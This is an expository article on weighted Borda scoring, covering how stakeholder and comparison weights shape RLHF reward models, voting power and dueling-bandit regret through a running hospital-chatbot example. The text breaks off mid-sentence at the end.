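# Weighted Borda scoring across stakeholders: whose preferences a learned objective reflects

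## Rankings, points and learned objectives

A Borda score combines several rankings of the same options into one. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the totals determine the collective order. Clubs, committees and a few national electorates have voted this way. The rule also matters for artificial intelligence because developers use the judgments of many people who disagree to train a system toward a single objective. A weighted Borda score counts some voters, or some comparisons between options, more than others, so whoever sets the weights helps determine whose preferences the finished system serves.

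Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot for its patients and must decide how the chatbot should respond when someone asks for the dose of a common painkiller. It could state only the usual dose (A), state the dose and ask what other medicines the person takes (B), or give no dose and send the person to a pharmacist (C). Patients want a quick answer and rank the options A, B, C. The hospital's pharmacists worry about drug interactions and rank them B, C, A. Since there will be only one chatbot, the hospital has to decide which response the training should reward.

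### Counting points and counting wins

The patients and the pharmacists are stakeholders. A stakeholder is any source of a ranking that somebody wants to combine with others, whether a person, a group, a written principle or even a moral theory. Constitutional AI already uses written principles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a method in which a language model compares pairs of outputs using a list of principles, and its judgments replace human ones.

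A ranking orders the options from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a strict ranking as one that covers every pair of options, never places an option above itself, and is transitive, which means that anyone who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The pairwise preference share P(a,b) is the share of stakeholders who prefer option a to option b. If the rankings allow ties, a tie counts as one half, so P(a,b) and P(b,a) always add up to 1. In the hospital, P(A,B) is 1/2 because the patients prefer A and the pharmacists prefer B. P(A,C) is also 1/2, and P(B,C) is 1.

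The plain Borda count assigns points to options by their position in each ranking. With m options, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place.

| Option | Points from patients | Points from pharmacists | Total | Two-way comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | patients: over B, over C |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | patients: over C; pharmacists: over C, over A |
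| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | pharmacists: over A |

The number of wins in the last column always matches the total. An option in second place out of three has one option below it, so it earns one point and wins exactly one of that stakeholder's two-way comparisons. Points and wins are equal in this way for every place in every ranking, so their sums must be equal.

This means an option's Borda score can also be written as its average pairwise preference share against the other options, which is the form that matters most for machine learning. For A, B and C the averages are 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4. Multiplying them by four (two stakeholders times two rival options) gives the original points. Some definitions, including the one in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), also compare each option with itself and count that as a tie. The averages then become 1/2, 2/3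 and 1/3, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman and philosopher, proposed the Borda count in the 1430s for electing the Holy Roman Emperor, according to McLean, Lorrey and Colomer in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician, presented it to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770, apparently without knowing of Nicholas's proposal, and published it in 1784.

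Borda criticized the ordinary ballot, in which each elector names one candidate. His example in *On elections by ballot* has 21 electors, of whom eight vote for one candidate, seven for a second and six for a third. The first candidate wins, although 13 of the 21 would rather have had either of the other two. Borda gave three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a last, which produced totals of 37, 42 and 47 and reversed the order. Counting each candidate's votes in head-to-head contests gave 16, 21 and 26. Each figure is 21 lower because the points method gave one point per elector even for last place. He proved that the two counts always agree in this way. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, suggests that Borda may have added the second count to meet resistance to the first, since nobody objects to an election between two candidates.

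Borda's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the steps between ranks are equal, because an elector who ranks three candidates gives no reason to think that the middle one is closer to the top than to the bottom. The second is a "supposed equality among all the electors", which makes a first place worth the same whoever awards it.

His contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet considered which option wins each head-to-head contest and ignored the margin. A Condorcet winner beats every other option by majority, with a pairwise preference share above 1/2 in each contest. The hospital has none because A and B tie. Adding the hospital's lawyers, who rank the options C, B, A, makes B the Condorcet winner, since two thirds of the stakeholders prefer it to A and two thirds prefer it to C. B also has the most Borda points, with four against three for C and two for A, though the two methods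 can choose different winners in other cases.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. For example, the lawyers might decide that asking about other medicines looks too much like individual medical advice, and rank the options C, A, B. Two thirds would then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Every option loses to another, even though each stakeholder's ranking is consistent. The Borda count gives each option three points, so they tie.

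### From comparisons to a learned objective

A chatbot can give too many answers for anyone to rank them all, so developers collect a large number of comparisons between answers instead. Training infers a scoring function, the learned objective, from these comparisons and adjusts the system to maximise it. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts among the important tools for deploying the latest machine learning systems.

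A learned objective starts with labels from human annotators, who pick the better of two responses that a language model wrote to the same prompt. If annotators rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs.

The developer then fits scores to the labels, most often with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring a to b is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

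chance of preferring a to b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Each label adds a penalty, and the fit minimizes the total. The penalty is 0.13 if the response the annotator chose leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. With two responses and 100 labels, 70 of them for a, the best lead for a is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance of being chosen.

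With real data, a neural network called the reward model produces the scores. It gives any response a single number, including responses that no annotator has seen. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system that works this way. Its developers trained one reward model to score responses individually and another to compare them in pairs. They used the individual scores to guide the chatbot's training, and used both models to measure how often a new version beat an old one.

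The last step changes the policy, the rule (possibly a random one) by which the system chooses its responses. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses with high reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, Halpern and colleagues note, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high reward. If the two earlier responses, whose rewards differ by 0.85, start out equally likely, then at β = 1 the trained system gives response a 70% of the time, which happens to match the annotators. At β = 5 the figure rises to about 99%, and the response that 30 annotators in 100 preferred nearly disappears, turning up about once in seventy tries.

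All 100 annotators may have wanted the same thing, with some of them misjudging which response provided it, or 70 may have wanted one thing and 30 another. The fitted gap is 0.85 in both cases. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume the first explanation, in which one true reward function lies behind the labels and the rest is noise.

The ambiguity long predates machine learning, and McLean and colleagues find both readings in medieval writing on elections. Ramon Llull, a Majorcan theologian whose work Cusanus knew, saw voting as a way to pool imperfect judgments of God's will. Cusanus, who was writing about imperial electors with rival territorial interests, saw it as a way to settle whose interests would prevail. Pooling annotators' labels makes sense as a way to correct errors, but if the annotators want different things, it also decides between them, even if nobody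 intended it to.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on which pairs the developer sampled, the assumed model of the labels and the loss function, so the score is not a neutral measure of "human preference". Methods that train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. Under ideal conditions, the score ranks responses by their Borda scores, although nobody chose that rule.

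### What every rule gives up

Developers cannot simply switch to a rule with every desirable property, because in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule for combining rankings exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions. The rule should accept any combination of individual rankings. It should always return an ordering, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ordering should rank that option higher. No single person's preferences should always prevail. And the collective order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two against each other, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Each condition sounds mild, but no rule satisfies all five when there are more than two options.

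Majority comparison failed to return an ordering with the lawyers' second ranking. The Borda count fails independence. With only the patients and the pharmacists voting, B led A by three points to two. If the patients now move C above B and the pharmacists move C below A, neither group has changed its mind about A and B. But the patients' ranking becomes A, C, B and the pharmacists' becomes B, A, C, which gives A three points and B two. The hospital's choice changes from B to A because the groups moved C, which came last both times.

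One can defend letting C's position affect the comparison between A and B, because where C stands in a ranking carries some information about how far apart A and B are. Conitzer and colleagues conclude more generally that a rule for combining rankings has to relax independence somewhere to avoid giving power to a dictator, an oligarchy or people with vetoes.

Many rules do so, and they can produce different results. In an example from the same paper, 23 voters rank three options, and three rules give different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count puts C first and A last. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, puts A first and C last. Ranked pairs, which resolves a majority cycle by dropping its narrowest victory, puts B first. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings. Grades would give a rule more information, but comparison labels don't contain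 them. A developer who fits one reward model to such labels has chosen a rule, whether or not they realize it.

### Three places for a weight

Borda treated electors as equals, but voting systems don't have to. McLean and colleagues report that the Council of Constance (1414–1417) voted by nations so that the Italians, who had the most bishoprics, could not win every decision by numbers alone. The most obvious weights are those on voters, but the preference learning literature also uses two other kinds, sometimes written with the same letter.

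The stakeholder weight λ_j is stakeholder j's share of the total vote, and the weights sum to 1. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) computes Borda scores with weights of this kind, multiplying the points from each ranking by the share of the population that holds it.

The comparison weight w is a probability distribution over the opponents an option is compared with. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) uses such a weight in its weighted Borda score, which reduces to the ordinary Borda score when every option is equally likely to be the opponent.

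The objective weight vector v_j records how much stakeholder j cares about each of several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives every annotator a similar vector, written w, over shared components of reward.

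## Weighting the stakeholders

So far the hospital has counted its patients, pharmacists and lawyers equally. It might want to give more weight to the patients, since the chatbot is for them, or to the pharmacists, since they know which drugs interact. The patients (group 1) rank the options A, B, C; the pharmacists (group 2) rank them B, C, A; and the lawyers (group 3) rank them C, B, A in the first of their two rankings, which is the one used here.

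With stakeholder weights λ_j that sum to 1, the Borda score of an option a is

B(a) = Σ_j λ_j (m − rank_j(a))

where m is the number of options and rank_j(a) is the place of a in stakeholder j's ranking, counting from 1 at the top. The bracket holds the ordinary Borda points, which the formula multiplies by each group's weight before adding them up.

Option A gets two points from group 1 and none from the other groups, so its score is 2λ_1. Option B gets one point from group 1, two from group 2 and one from group 3. Its score is λ_1 + 2λ_2 + λ_3, which equals 1 + λ_2 because the weights sum to 1. Option C scores λ_2 + 2λ_3.

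| Weights of groups 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 | B |
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.65 | A |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.55 | B |

With weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, B wins even though group 1 holds a majority and puts A first. In the last row, group 1 has the same 0.60 that won it the decision two rows earlier, but it loses because some of the lawyers' weight has moved to the pharmacists. Both the pharmacists and the lawyers put A last, but the division of the remaining 0.40 between them still matters to group 1 because the pharmacists give B two points and the lawyers give it only one.

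### Ballots, pairs and small changes

A weight of 0.60 has the same effect as 60 ballots in a hundred. If 60 people vote A, B, C, 15 vote B, C, A and 25 vote C, B, A, the plain Borda count gives 120, 115 and 65 points, which are the weighted scores times a hundred. In *Weighted Committee Games*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2017) define weighted voting for any rule that treats ballots alike as applying the rule after entering each voter's ranking as many times as the voter has votes. So a group that supplies 60% of the rankings in a pool has a weight of 0.60, whether or not anyone intended this.

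The definition also means that a weighted rule keeps many of the strengths and weaknesses of the plain one. For example, Kurz and colleagues note that under scoring rules such as Borda's, a group cannot get a worse result by casting more votes. Extra ballots from a group add more points to the options it ranks higher, so if they change the winner, the group prefers the new winner to the old one. Under rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, casting more votes can sometimes give the group a worse result.

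As in the plain count, an option's score is the sum of its pairwise preference shares against the other options, but the shares are now weighted. With weights of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, option A has a share of 0.60 against B and 0.60 against C, for a score of 1.20. B has 0.40 against A and 0.75 against C, for a score of 1.15. A leads B by 0.20 in their pairwise comparison but by only 0.05 in total score, because B does better than A against C.

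Each weight multiplies a fixed number of points, so the score is linear in the weights and one can calculate the effect of a small change in advance. In the second row of the table, A leads B by 0.05. Moving one percentage point of weight from group 1 (the patients) to group 2 (the pharmacists) lowers A's score by 0.02 and raises B's by 0.01, which shrinks the lead by 0.03. Moving two percentage points is therefore enough to put B ahead and change the chatbot's answer. Moving one point from group 1 to group 3 shrinks the lead by 0.02, and moving one from group 3 to group 2 shrinks it by 0.01.

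Linearity also helps with compromises. If two managers propose different weights and B wins under both, B also wins under any average of them. If one manager proposes the second row of the table and the other the third, the midpoint is 0.575, 0.20 and 0.225. The scores are also midpoints, 1.15 for A and 1.20 for B, so B wins and the manager whose weights favored B gets the whole decision.

### Where the winner changes

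A and B tie when 2λ_1 = 1 + λ_2, where λ_2 is the pharmacists' weight. Group 1's preference between the two prevails only if its weight, λ_1, exceeds (1 + λ_2)/2. This threshold is 0.50 when the pharmacists have no weight, 0.55 when they have 0.10, and 0.60 when they have 0.20. It reaches its maximum of two thirds when the pharmacists hold all the remaining weight.

The condition for C, the lawyers' favourite, to win is simpler. C beats B when λ_2 + 2λ_3 > 1 + λ_2, which simplifies to λ_3 > 1/2. C then also beats A, because C's score is above 1 and A's is below 1 when group 1 has less than half the weight.

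Each possible set of weights corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners each give all the weight to one group. The two conditions are straight lines that cut the triangle into three regions. C wins in the quarter of the triangle at the lawyers' corner, A wins in the sixth at the patients' corner, and B wins in the remaining seven twelfths. If the weights were picked uniformly at random, B would win more often than A and C combined, as one would expect of an option that no group ranks last.

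The winner stays the same as the weights vary within a region, then changes abruptly at the border. Boudourides (2026) uses this property in *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks*, which models people who repeatedly revise their rankings. Each person averages their neighbours' Borda scores, weighted by how much each neighbour matters to them, and moves towards the resulting ranking. As the scores change gradually, that ranking stays the same until two of them cross. On some networks the group's rankings cycle indefinitely, even though nobody's weights change.

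How precisely we need to know the weights therefore depends on where they lie. Kurz and colleagues make the same point about opinion polls, where a larger error is acceptable in the middle of a region than at its edge. An estimate of λ_1 that is off by three points would be harmless at equal weights but could change the result at weights of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25.

### How much weight guarantees a first choice

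Group 1's threshold moved between one half and two thirds because the other groups' rankings were fixed and only their weights varied. Suppose instead that a bloc with share q wants to be sure of its first choice, a, whatever everyone else does. The worst case is that all the others rank a last and agree on the same rival, b, as their first choice, while the bloc itself has b in second place. Then

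B(a) = q(m − 1)

B(b) = q(m − 2) + (1 − q)(m − 1) = (m − 1) − q

and a wins only if qm > m − 1, so q must be greater than (m − 1)/m.

The threshold is an ordinary majority with two options, two thirds with three, 75% with four, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Chen and Finocchiaro (2024), in *Robustness of voting mechanisms to external information in expectation*, use the same threshold to bound the chance that a given option wins, and note that it approaches the entire electorate as the number of options grows. Under plurality, where only first places count, half the votes are enough however many options there are.

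The reason is that ballots can separate two options by different amounts. A ballot from the bloc that ranks a one place above b puts a one point ahead. A hostile ballot that ranks b first and a last puts b ahead by m − 1 points. One outsider can therefore cancel two members of the bloc when there are three options, and nine when there are ten, so a fixed weight guarantees less as options are added. A stakeholder with a weight of 0.70 can force its first choice from among three options but cannot be sure of it with four. A weight of 0.95 is enough for up to 19 options, but a language model can write far more than 19 replies to a prompt.

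Blocking an option is much easier. If a bloc with more than half the weight ranks a last, a gets points only from the other stakeholders and scores less than (m − 1)/2. This is the average score across all options, so at least one of them must beat a. The result holds for any number of options. In *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, Kondratev and Nesterov (2018) compare voting rules by the smallest share a bloc needs to guarantee a win for one of its favourites and the smallest share it needs to veto the options it likes least. Rules that make it easy to guarantee a win generally make it easy to veto too. Borda is one of three exceptions they found, because a majority can't easily impose its choice but a bloc can veto an option fairly easily. They conclude that, of the rules they studied, these exceptions are the best at protecting minorities.

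Such a threshold describes the worst case, in which everyone outside the bloc is united against it. When opinions are more mixed, smaller shares matter a good deal, and measuring how much requires a different method.

### Weight and influence

The regions in the triangle apply to one particular set of rankings. With three groups and three options, there are 216 combinations of strict rankings, each with its own borders. Kurz and colleagues in effect overlay all these borders. Two sets of weights count as equivalent, even if the numbers differ, when they produce the same winner for all 216 combinations.

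With two options, different weights often produce the same results. Shareholders with 6, 5 and 2 million shares have the same power as three shareholders with equal holdings, since any two of them make a majority. The same is true of holdings of 48%, 24% and 28%. With three or more options, the number of weightings that differ in their results depends on the voting rule. The table gives the counts for three voters, treating weightings as the same if they differ only in which voter holds which weight. Copeland's rule elects the option that wins the most pairwise majority contests.

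| Rule | Three options | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Plurality | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Borda | 51 | 505 | at least 2,251 |

With three options, adding a fourth voter raises the number of distinct Borda weightings, meaning those that can lead to different choices, from 51 to 5,255. The four-voter figures for plurality and Copeland are 34 and 9. Under Copeland's rule, weights of 49, 49 and 1 lead to the same choices as equal weights, so a dispute between stakeholders over which to adopt would not affect the outcome. Some Borda weightings are also equivalent, such as 5, 2 and 1 and 7, 3 and 1 when there are three options. But such equivalences are rarer under Borda, and the number of distinct weightings grows without limit as options are added, so disputes about weights are likely to affect the outcome.

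Equivalence shows whether two weightings differ, but not how much influence either one gives a particular voter. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2020) measure that influence in *Influence in Weighted Committees*. They treat every combination of rankings as equally likely, replace one voter's ranking with a random different one, and record how often the winner changes. They scale the result so that a voter who always decides the winner alone scores 1 and a voter who never affects the winner scores 0.

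Their example is a hiring committee with three groups of six, five and three members, each of which votes as a bloc. Suppose the group of six ranks the candidates b, c, a, the group of five a, b, c, and the group of three c, b, a. Candidate b wins with 20 Borda points against 12 for c and 10 for a. The largest group could change the winner by submitting any of four of its five other possible rankings, and the middle group could do so with three of its five. The smallest group could not change the winner. Repeating this for all 216 combinations of rankings gives the following influence scores.

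| Rule, with three candidates | Group of 6 | Group of 5 | Group of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Plurality with a runoff | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Borda | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Copeland | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The groups hold 43%, 36% and 21% of the votes, and under Borda they have 42%, 36% and 22% of the total influence. Kurz and colleagues add up the differences between each group's share of votes and its share of influence and get 2.7% for Borda, 14.3% for plurality, 19.2% for a runoff and 23.8% for Copeland. Of the rules they tested, Borda matches influence to votes most closely for most ways of dividing the votes among three groups.

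Under Borda, the largest group's influence score rises with the number of candidates, from 0.68 with three to 0.76 with five. The threshold of (m − 1)/m also rises with the number of candidates, but the two results are consistent. The threshold is for the case where the other groups unite against the largest group, while the influence score is an average over cases where they usually do not.

The rules differ most when one group has a small majority. If group 1 in the hospital had a weight of 0.55, it would decide the outcome alone under plurality, a runoff or Copeland's rule. Under Borda, groups 2 and 3, which hold the other 0.45, can still change the outcome, and they do with the rankings in the running example.

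The same researchers applied both methods to the International Monetary Fund, whose 24 executive directors cast votes in proportion to the financial contributions of the countries they represent. A reform that took effect in 2016 moved votes towards emerging economies and raised China's share from 3.8% to 6.1%. Kurz and colleagues found that, with three shortlisted candidates for managing director, the old and new weights would produce different winners in about 5% of all possible combinations of rankings. Using Copeland's rule instead of plurality would change the winner in almost 15%.

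The influence scores follow a similar pattern. Under plurality, China's score rises from 0.12 to 0.20 with the reform, while Saudi Arabia's falls by about 27%. The United States has 16.5% of the votes and an influence of 0.70 under plurality, 0.68 under Copeland and 0.67 with a runoff. It has 2.7 times China's votes and, under plurality, about 3.6 times its influence. Kurz and colleagues report that, for 20 of the 24 directors, the choice among these rules changes influence more than the reform did. They did not calculate the IMF figures for Borda. When they asked the Fund what "a majority of the votes cast" meant with three candidates, it did not specify a rule. The members had therefore negotiated the weights for years without settling the more important question of which voting rule to use.

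A voter can influence the outcome without getting their first choice, for example by deciding which of two disliked options wins. Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2024), in *Voting Rules and Voting Success in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings*, therefore calculate how often each voter's first choice wins. Their example has three options and three shareholders with 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes, again with all combinations of rankings equally likely. The shareholders get their first choice 68%, 60% and 51% of the time under Borda, 78%, 56% and 56% under plurality, and 63% each under Copeland's rule. An outsider with no vote would get their first choice a third of the time.

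If the smallest shareholder sold 9% of the votes to the middle one, only the Borda outcomes would change. Hörner and colleagues also examined the ten largest shareholders in each S&P 100 company and found that Borda links votes to success more closely than the other rules do. That is an advantage for anyone who wants stakeholders' influence to match their stated weights. The shareholder with 20% of the votes would do better under Copeland's rule, getting their first choice 63% of the time instead of 51% under Borda.

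All these figures depend on the assumption that every ranking is equally likely and that voters' rankings are independent, which is hardly ever true of real stakeholders. Kurz and colleagues repeated the committee calculation with rankings that tend to agree, and the three influence scores under Borda fell to 0.62, 0.55 and 0.30, in the same order as before. But a general tendency to agree is still only a mild departure from the assumption. In the hospital, the pharmacists and lawyers agree about A in particular, and an average over hypothetical electorates would not show that moving a point of weight between them helps to decide whether the patients win.

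### Ranking an AI agent's plans

Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra (2025), in *Lark*, use the weighted score inside an AI system that writes plans for problems with several interested parties, such as where to build infrastructure or how to handle a clinical decision. A language model proposes a set of strategies and revises some of them. Stakeholders rank the whole set, and the system combines their rankings with the formula

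B(x_i) = Σ_j w_j (k − rank_j(x_i))

where k is the number of strategies and w_j is the "influence weight" of stakeholder j. The weights sum to 1, so w_j is the stakeholder weight λ_j under another name. Strategies with high scores are more likely to be copied, and the model then adapts each copy to suit a particular group of stakeholders or a particular objective. The best k strategies go on to the next round.

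The stakeholders are simulated, so the rankings come from software rather than the people whose interests are at stake. Tanugula and colleagues do not explain who sets the weights or on what grounds. They describe the method as robust to strategic manipulation, which is doubtful for a Borda count.

Before selecting a strategy, the system also cuts the score of any strategy whose text exceeds a target length, in proportion to the excess. Suppose the three hospital options were strategies with scores of 1.20, 1.15 and 0.65, and A ran 10% over the target. With a penalty coefficient of 0.5, A's score would drop 5% to 1.14, just below B's. Whoever sets the length target can therefore overrule the stakeholders when scores are close.

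To test the system, Tanugula and colleagues wrote 30 artificial scenarios in six fields and had a language model grade the results of 14 systems on a 50-point scale. Lark averaged 29.4 after five rounds. A version that replaced the Borda count with "simple averaging" averaged 27.0, a statistically significant difference. This result is hard to interpret because averaging the stakeholders' ranks with the same weights would put the strategies in the same order as the Borda count. The simpler version must have averaged something else or dropped the weights, and the paper does not specify which. The grades measured completeness, feasibility, detail, respect for constraints and clarity, but not how well a plan matched the weighted rankings. No experiment varied the weights to see whether the plans changed with them.

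Lark also measures agreement among stakeholders with the coefficient of variation of the Borda scores, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. A higher value means stronger consensus, but the paper interprets it the opposite way. If everyone submits the same ranking of three strategies, the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the coefficient is 0.82, the maximum. If stakeholders with half the total weight rank them A, B, C and the rest rank them C, B, A, every strategy scores 1 and the coefficient is zero. The hospital's groups, weighted 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, have a coefficient of 0.25. The published algorithm does not use the coefficient to choose strategies, so the mistake does not affect the selection, but an operator who relied on the paper's interpretation would mistake a complete deadlock for perfect agreement.

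## Weighting the options used for comparison

Stakeholder weights determine how much each group's ranking counts. An option's score also depends on what it has to compete against, and so far every option has faced all the others equally often. Suk and Agarwal drop that restriction. They define the weighted Borda score of an option a as

b(a,w) = Σ_a′ P(a,a′) w(a′)

where the sum runs over all the options a′, including a itself, and w(a′) is the comparison weight on a′. The score is therefore the chance that a stakeholder prefers a to an opponent drawn at random from w. These weights lie on options, not on people. The people are already inside P, which pools their preferences using the stakeholder weights λ_j.

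In the hospital example, weights of 0.60 for the patients, 0.15 for the pharmacists and 0.25 for the lawyers make P(A,B) and P(A,C) both 0.60 and P(B,C) 0.75. An option compared with itself gets 0.50.

| Opponent | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 | A |
| Always B | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.250 | A |
| Always C | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.500 | B |
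| Each equally often | 0.567 | 0.550 | 0.383 | A |

A leads B by 0.10 when the opponent is A or B, and trails it by 0.15 when the opponent is C. A's overall lead is 0.10 − 0.25w(C), where w(C) is the share of comparisons in which C is the opponent. A wins if that share is below 40%, and B wins if it is higher. C never wins, because B does at least as well as C against every opponent. The hospital could therefore change the chatbot's answer by testing answers against C more often, even if everyone's rankings and voting weights stayed the same.

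The last row of the table is the ordinary Borda score. If there is a Condorcet winner and w puts all its weight on that option, the score recovers Condorcet's criterion. In the hospital example, the Condorcet winner is A. Against A, B scores 0.10 less than A does, which is the amount by which A's majority over B exceeds one half. Suk and Agarwal use this to treat the Borda and Condorcet criteria as one problem with different weights. However, setting the Condorcet weight requires already knowing the Condorcet winner.

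### Learning the scores from comparisons

Suk and Agarwal introduced the score for a learning problem called dueling bandits. In each round, a learner picks two options and observes only which one a person prefers. People disagree about the same pair, so the learner needs many rounds to estimate P.

People have to look at poor options while the learner finds out which ones are poor. Regret measures this by adding up, over all rounds, the average shortfall of the two options shown. An option's shortfall is how far its score lies below the best score. In the hospital example, with equal comparison weights, showing A and C together adds about 0.09 to the regret.

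*Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) explains why counting both options towards regret makes the problem considerably harder. A learner can estimate an option's Borda score by comparing it with random opponents and counting its wins. If only the option being tested counted towards regret, standard multi-armed bandit methods would apply, and regret over T rounds would grow as √T. But people see the random opponents too, so those count as well. On average, the opponents are worse than the best option by the same amount in every round, so regret grows in proportion to T.

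Suk and Agarwal's algorithm uses a set W of comparison weight vectors w. If the learner knows which w matters, W contains only that one. If not, W contains one vector for each option, with all the weight on that option. These vectors are enough because the gap between two options' scores is linear in w, so it is largest when a single opponent has all the weight.

In each round the algorithm draws two options, mostly from those it hasn't eliminated, and updates its estimate of b(a,w) for every w in W. Some pairs come up more often than others, so it divides each result by the probability of drawing that pair. If it draws A with probability 0.5 and then C with probability 0.1, the pair comes up in that order one round in twenty, and a win for A counts twenty times. The algorithm then eliminates any option that scores clearly lower than another remaining option over any stretch of rounds and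 under any w in W.

A dropped option can still appear as an opponent, because the learner can't estimate how A does against C without showing someone C. The algorithm therefore occasionally draws options from the vectors in W instead of from the remaining options. For a known w and K options, the probability of doing this in round t is (K/t)^(1/3), capped at 1. With three options, this is 10% after 3,000 rounds and 1% after three million. Because preferences may change over time, the algorithm also reruns itself at random moments with every option included, and it starts again if these reruns have ruled out every option.

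Close contests take many rounds to settle. Suk and Agarwal call an option's regret over n rounds significant once it reaches K^(1/3)n^(2/3). With equal comparison weights, C's regret would reach that threshold after about 490 rounds. B trails A by only one sixtieth, so its regret would take about 650,000 rounds.

### How fast regret grows

The table gives the worst-case growth of regret when preferences are stable, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

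| Situation | Regret | Increase if T grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet criterion alone | √(KT) | 32-fold |
| Comparison weight known | K^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 100-fold |
| Weight unknown, one option does best against every opponent | K^(2/3)T^(2/3) | 100-fold |
| Weight unknown, no such option | proportional to T | 1,000-fold |

Any known weight gives the same rate of learning as the ordinary Borda score, so a developer can weight the comparison options unequally without worsening that rate. If the winner under a known weight changes in ways that matter, the regret is multiplied by the cube root of the number of stable periods, so eight such periods would double it.

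Regret grows faster for Borda than for Condorcet because a learner may have to keep showing options already identified as bad. In one of Suk and Agarwal's proofs, two good options tie with each other and both beat a third about 90% of the time, but one beats it slightly more often. The learner can identify which one only by continuing to show the third. Under the Condorcet criterion, the two good options are equally acceptable, so the learner could stop showing the third. An algorithm that achieves the best rate for Borda must therefore give up the √T rate for Condorcet.

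The linear growth in the last row comes instead from not having decided how to weight the options used for comparison. In Suk and Agarwal's example, P(A,B) and P(A,C) are 0.6 and P(B,C) is 1, as they would be in the hospital if the lawyers gave all their weight to the pharmacists. A is then the Condorcet winner and B the Borda winner. An algorithm must show at least one of the three options in at least a third of the rounds, and for each option there is a w under which showing it that often causes a loss of at least T/45. More data would not help, because the result holds even if the algorithm knows P exactly.

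The dependence on K, the number of options, is awkward for a language model, which can write an enormous number of answers. Wu and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the probability of people preferring one option to another depends only on known features of the pair, such as the genres of two films, and on d unknown parameters. Regret then grows as d^(2/3)T^(2/3), regardless of K. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.

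*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) gives an algorithm for the ordinary Borda score when it is unknown whether preferences are stable. The algorithm starts by treating them as stable. It tries every pair, eliminates options by testing them against random opponents, and keeps sampling random pairs to check that the early results still hold. If they don't, it switches permanently to a strategy for preferences that change arbitrarily.

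With stable preferences, this algorithm's regret grows only with powers of log T, far slower than T^(2/3). But each inferior option adds an amount proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the option's Borda shortfall, so in the hospital B would add about 120 times as much as C. The rates in the table don't depend on Δ because they hold for the least favourable preferences. When preferences can change arbitrarily, the regret of Akash and colleagues' algorithm is again of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3) over long periods, apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than K^(1/3)T^(2/3) in that setting.

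### Can a comparison vector stand for a stakeholder?

A set of weight vectors could represent people who disagree about the benchmark. Suppose two hospital departments accept the same P but want to compare the chatbot with different services. One chooses the hospital's website, which gives answer A, and the other its phone line, which gives answer C. If the departments get weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted average scores are 0.530 for A and 0.505 for B.

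A single vector with 0.7 on A and 0.3 on C gives exactly the same scores. In general,

Σ_j λ_j b(a,w_j) = b(a, Σ_j λ_j w_j)

because the score is linear in w. As long as everyone shares the same P, averaging over vectors collapses to one averaged vector. A hospital whose departments all agreed on that vector from the start would get the same result, so the disagreement has no effect of its own.

These vectors also can't encode a preference for an answer. The lawyers want C, but no comparison weight makes C win. With stakeholder weights, C wins once the lawyers hold more than half the vote.

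The collapse no longer happens if each stakeholder j has their own preferences P_j as well as their own vector w_j. The score is then

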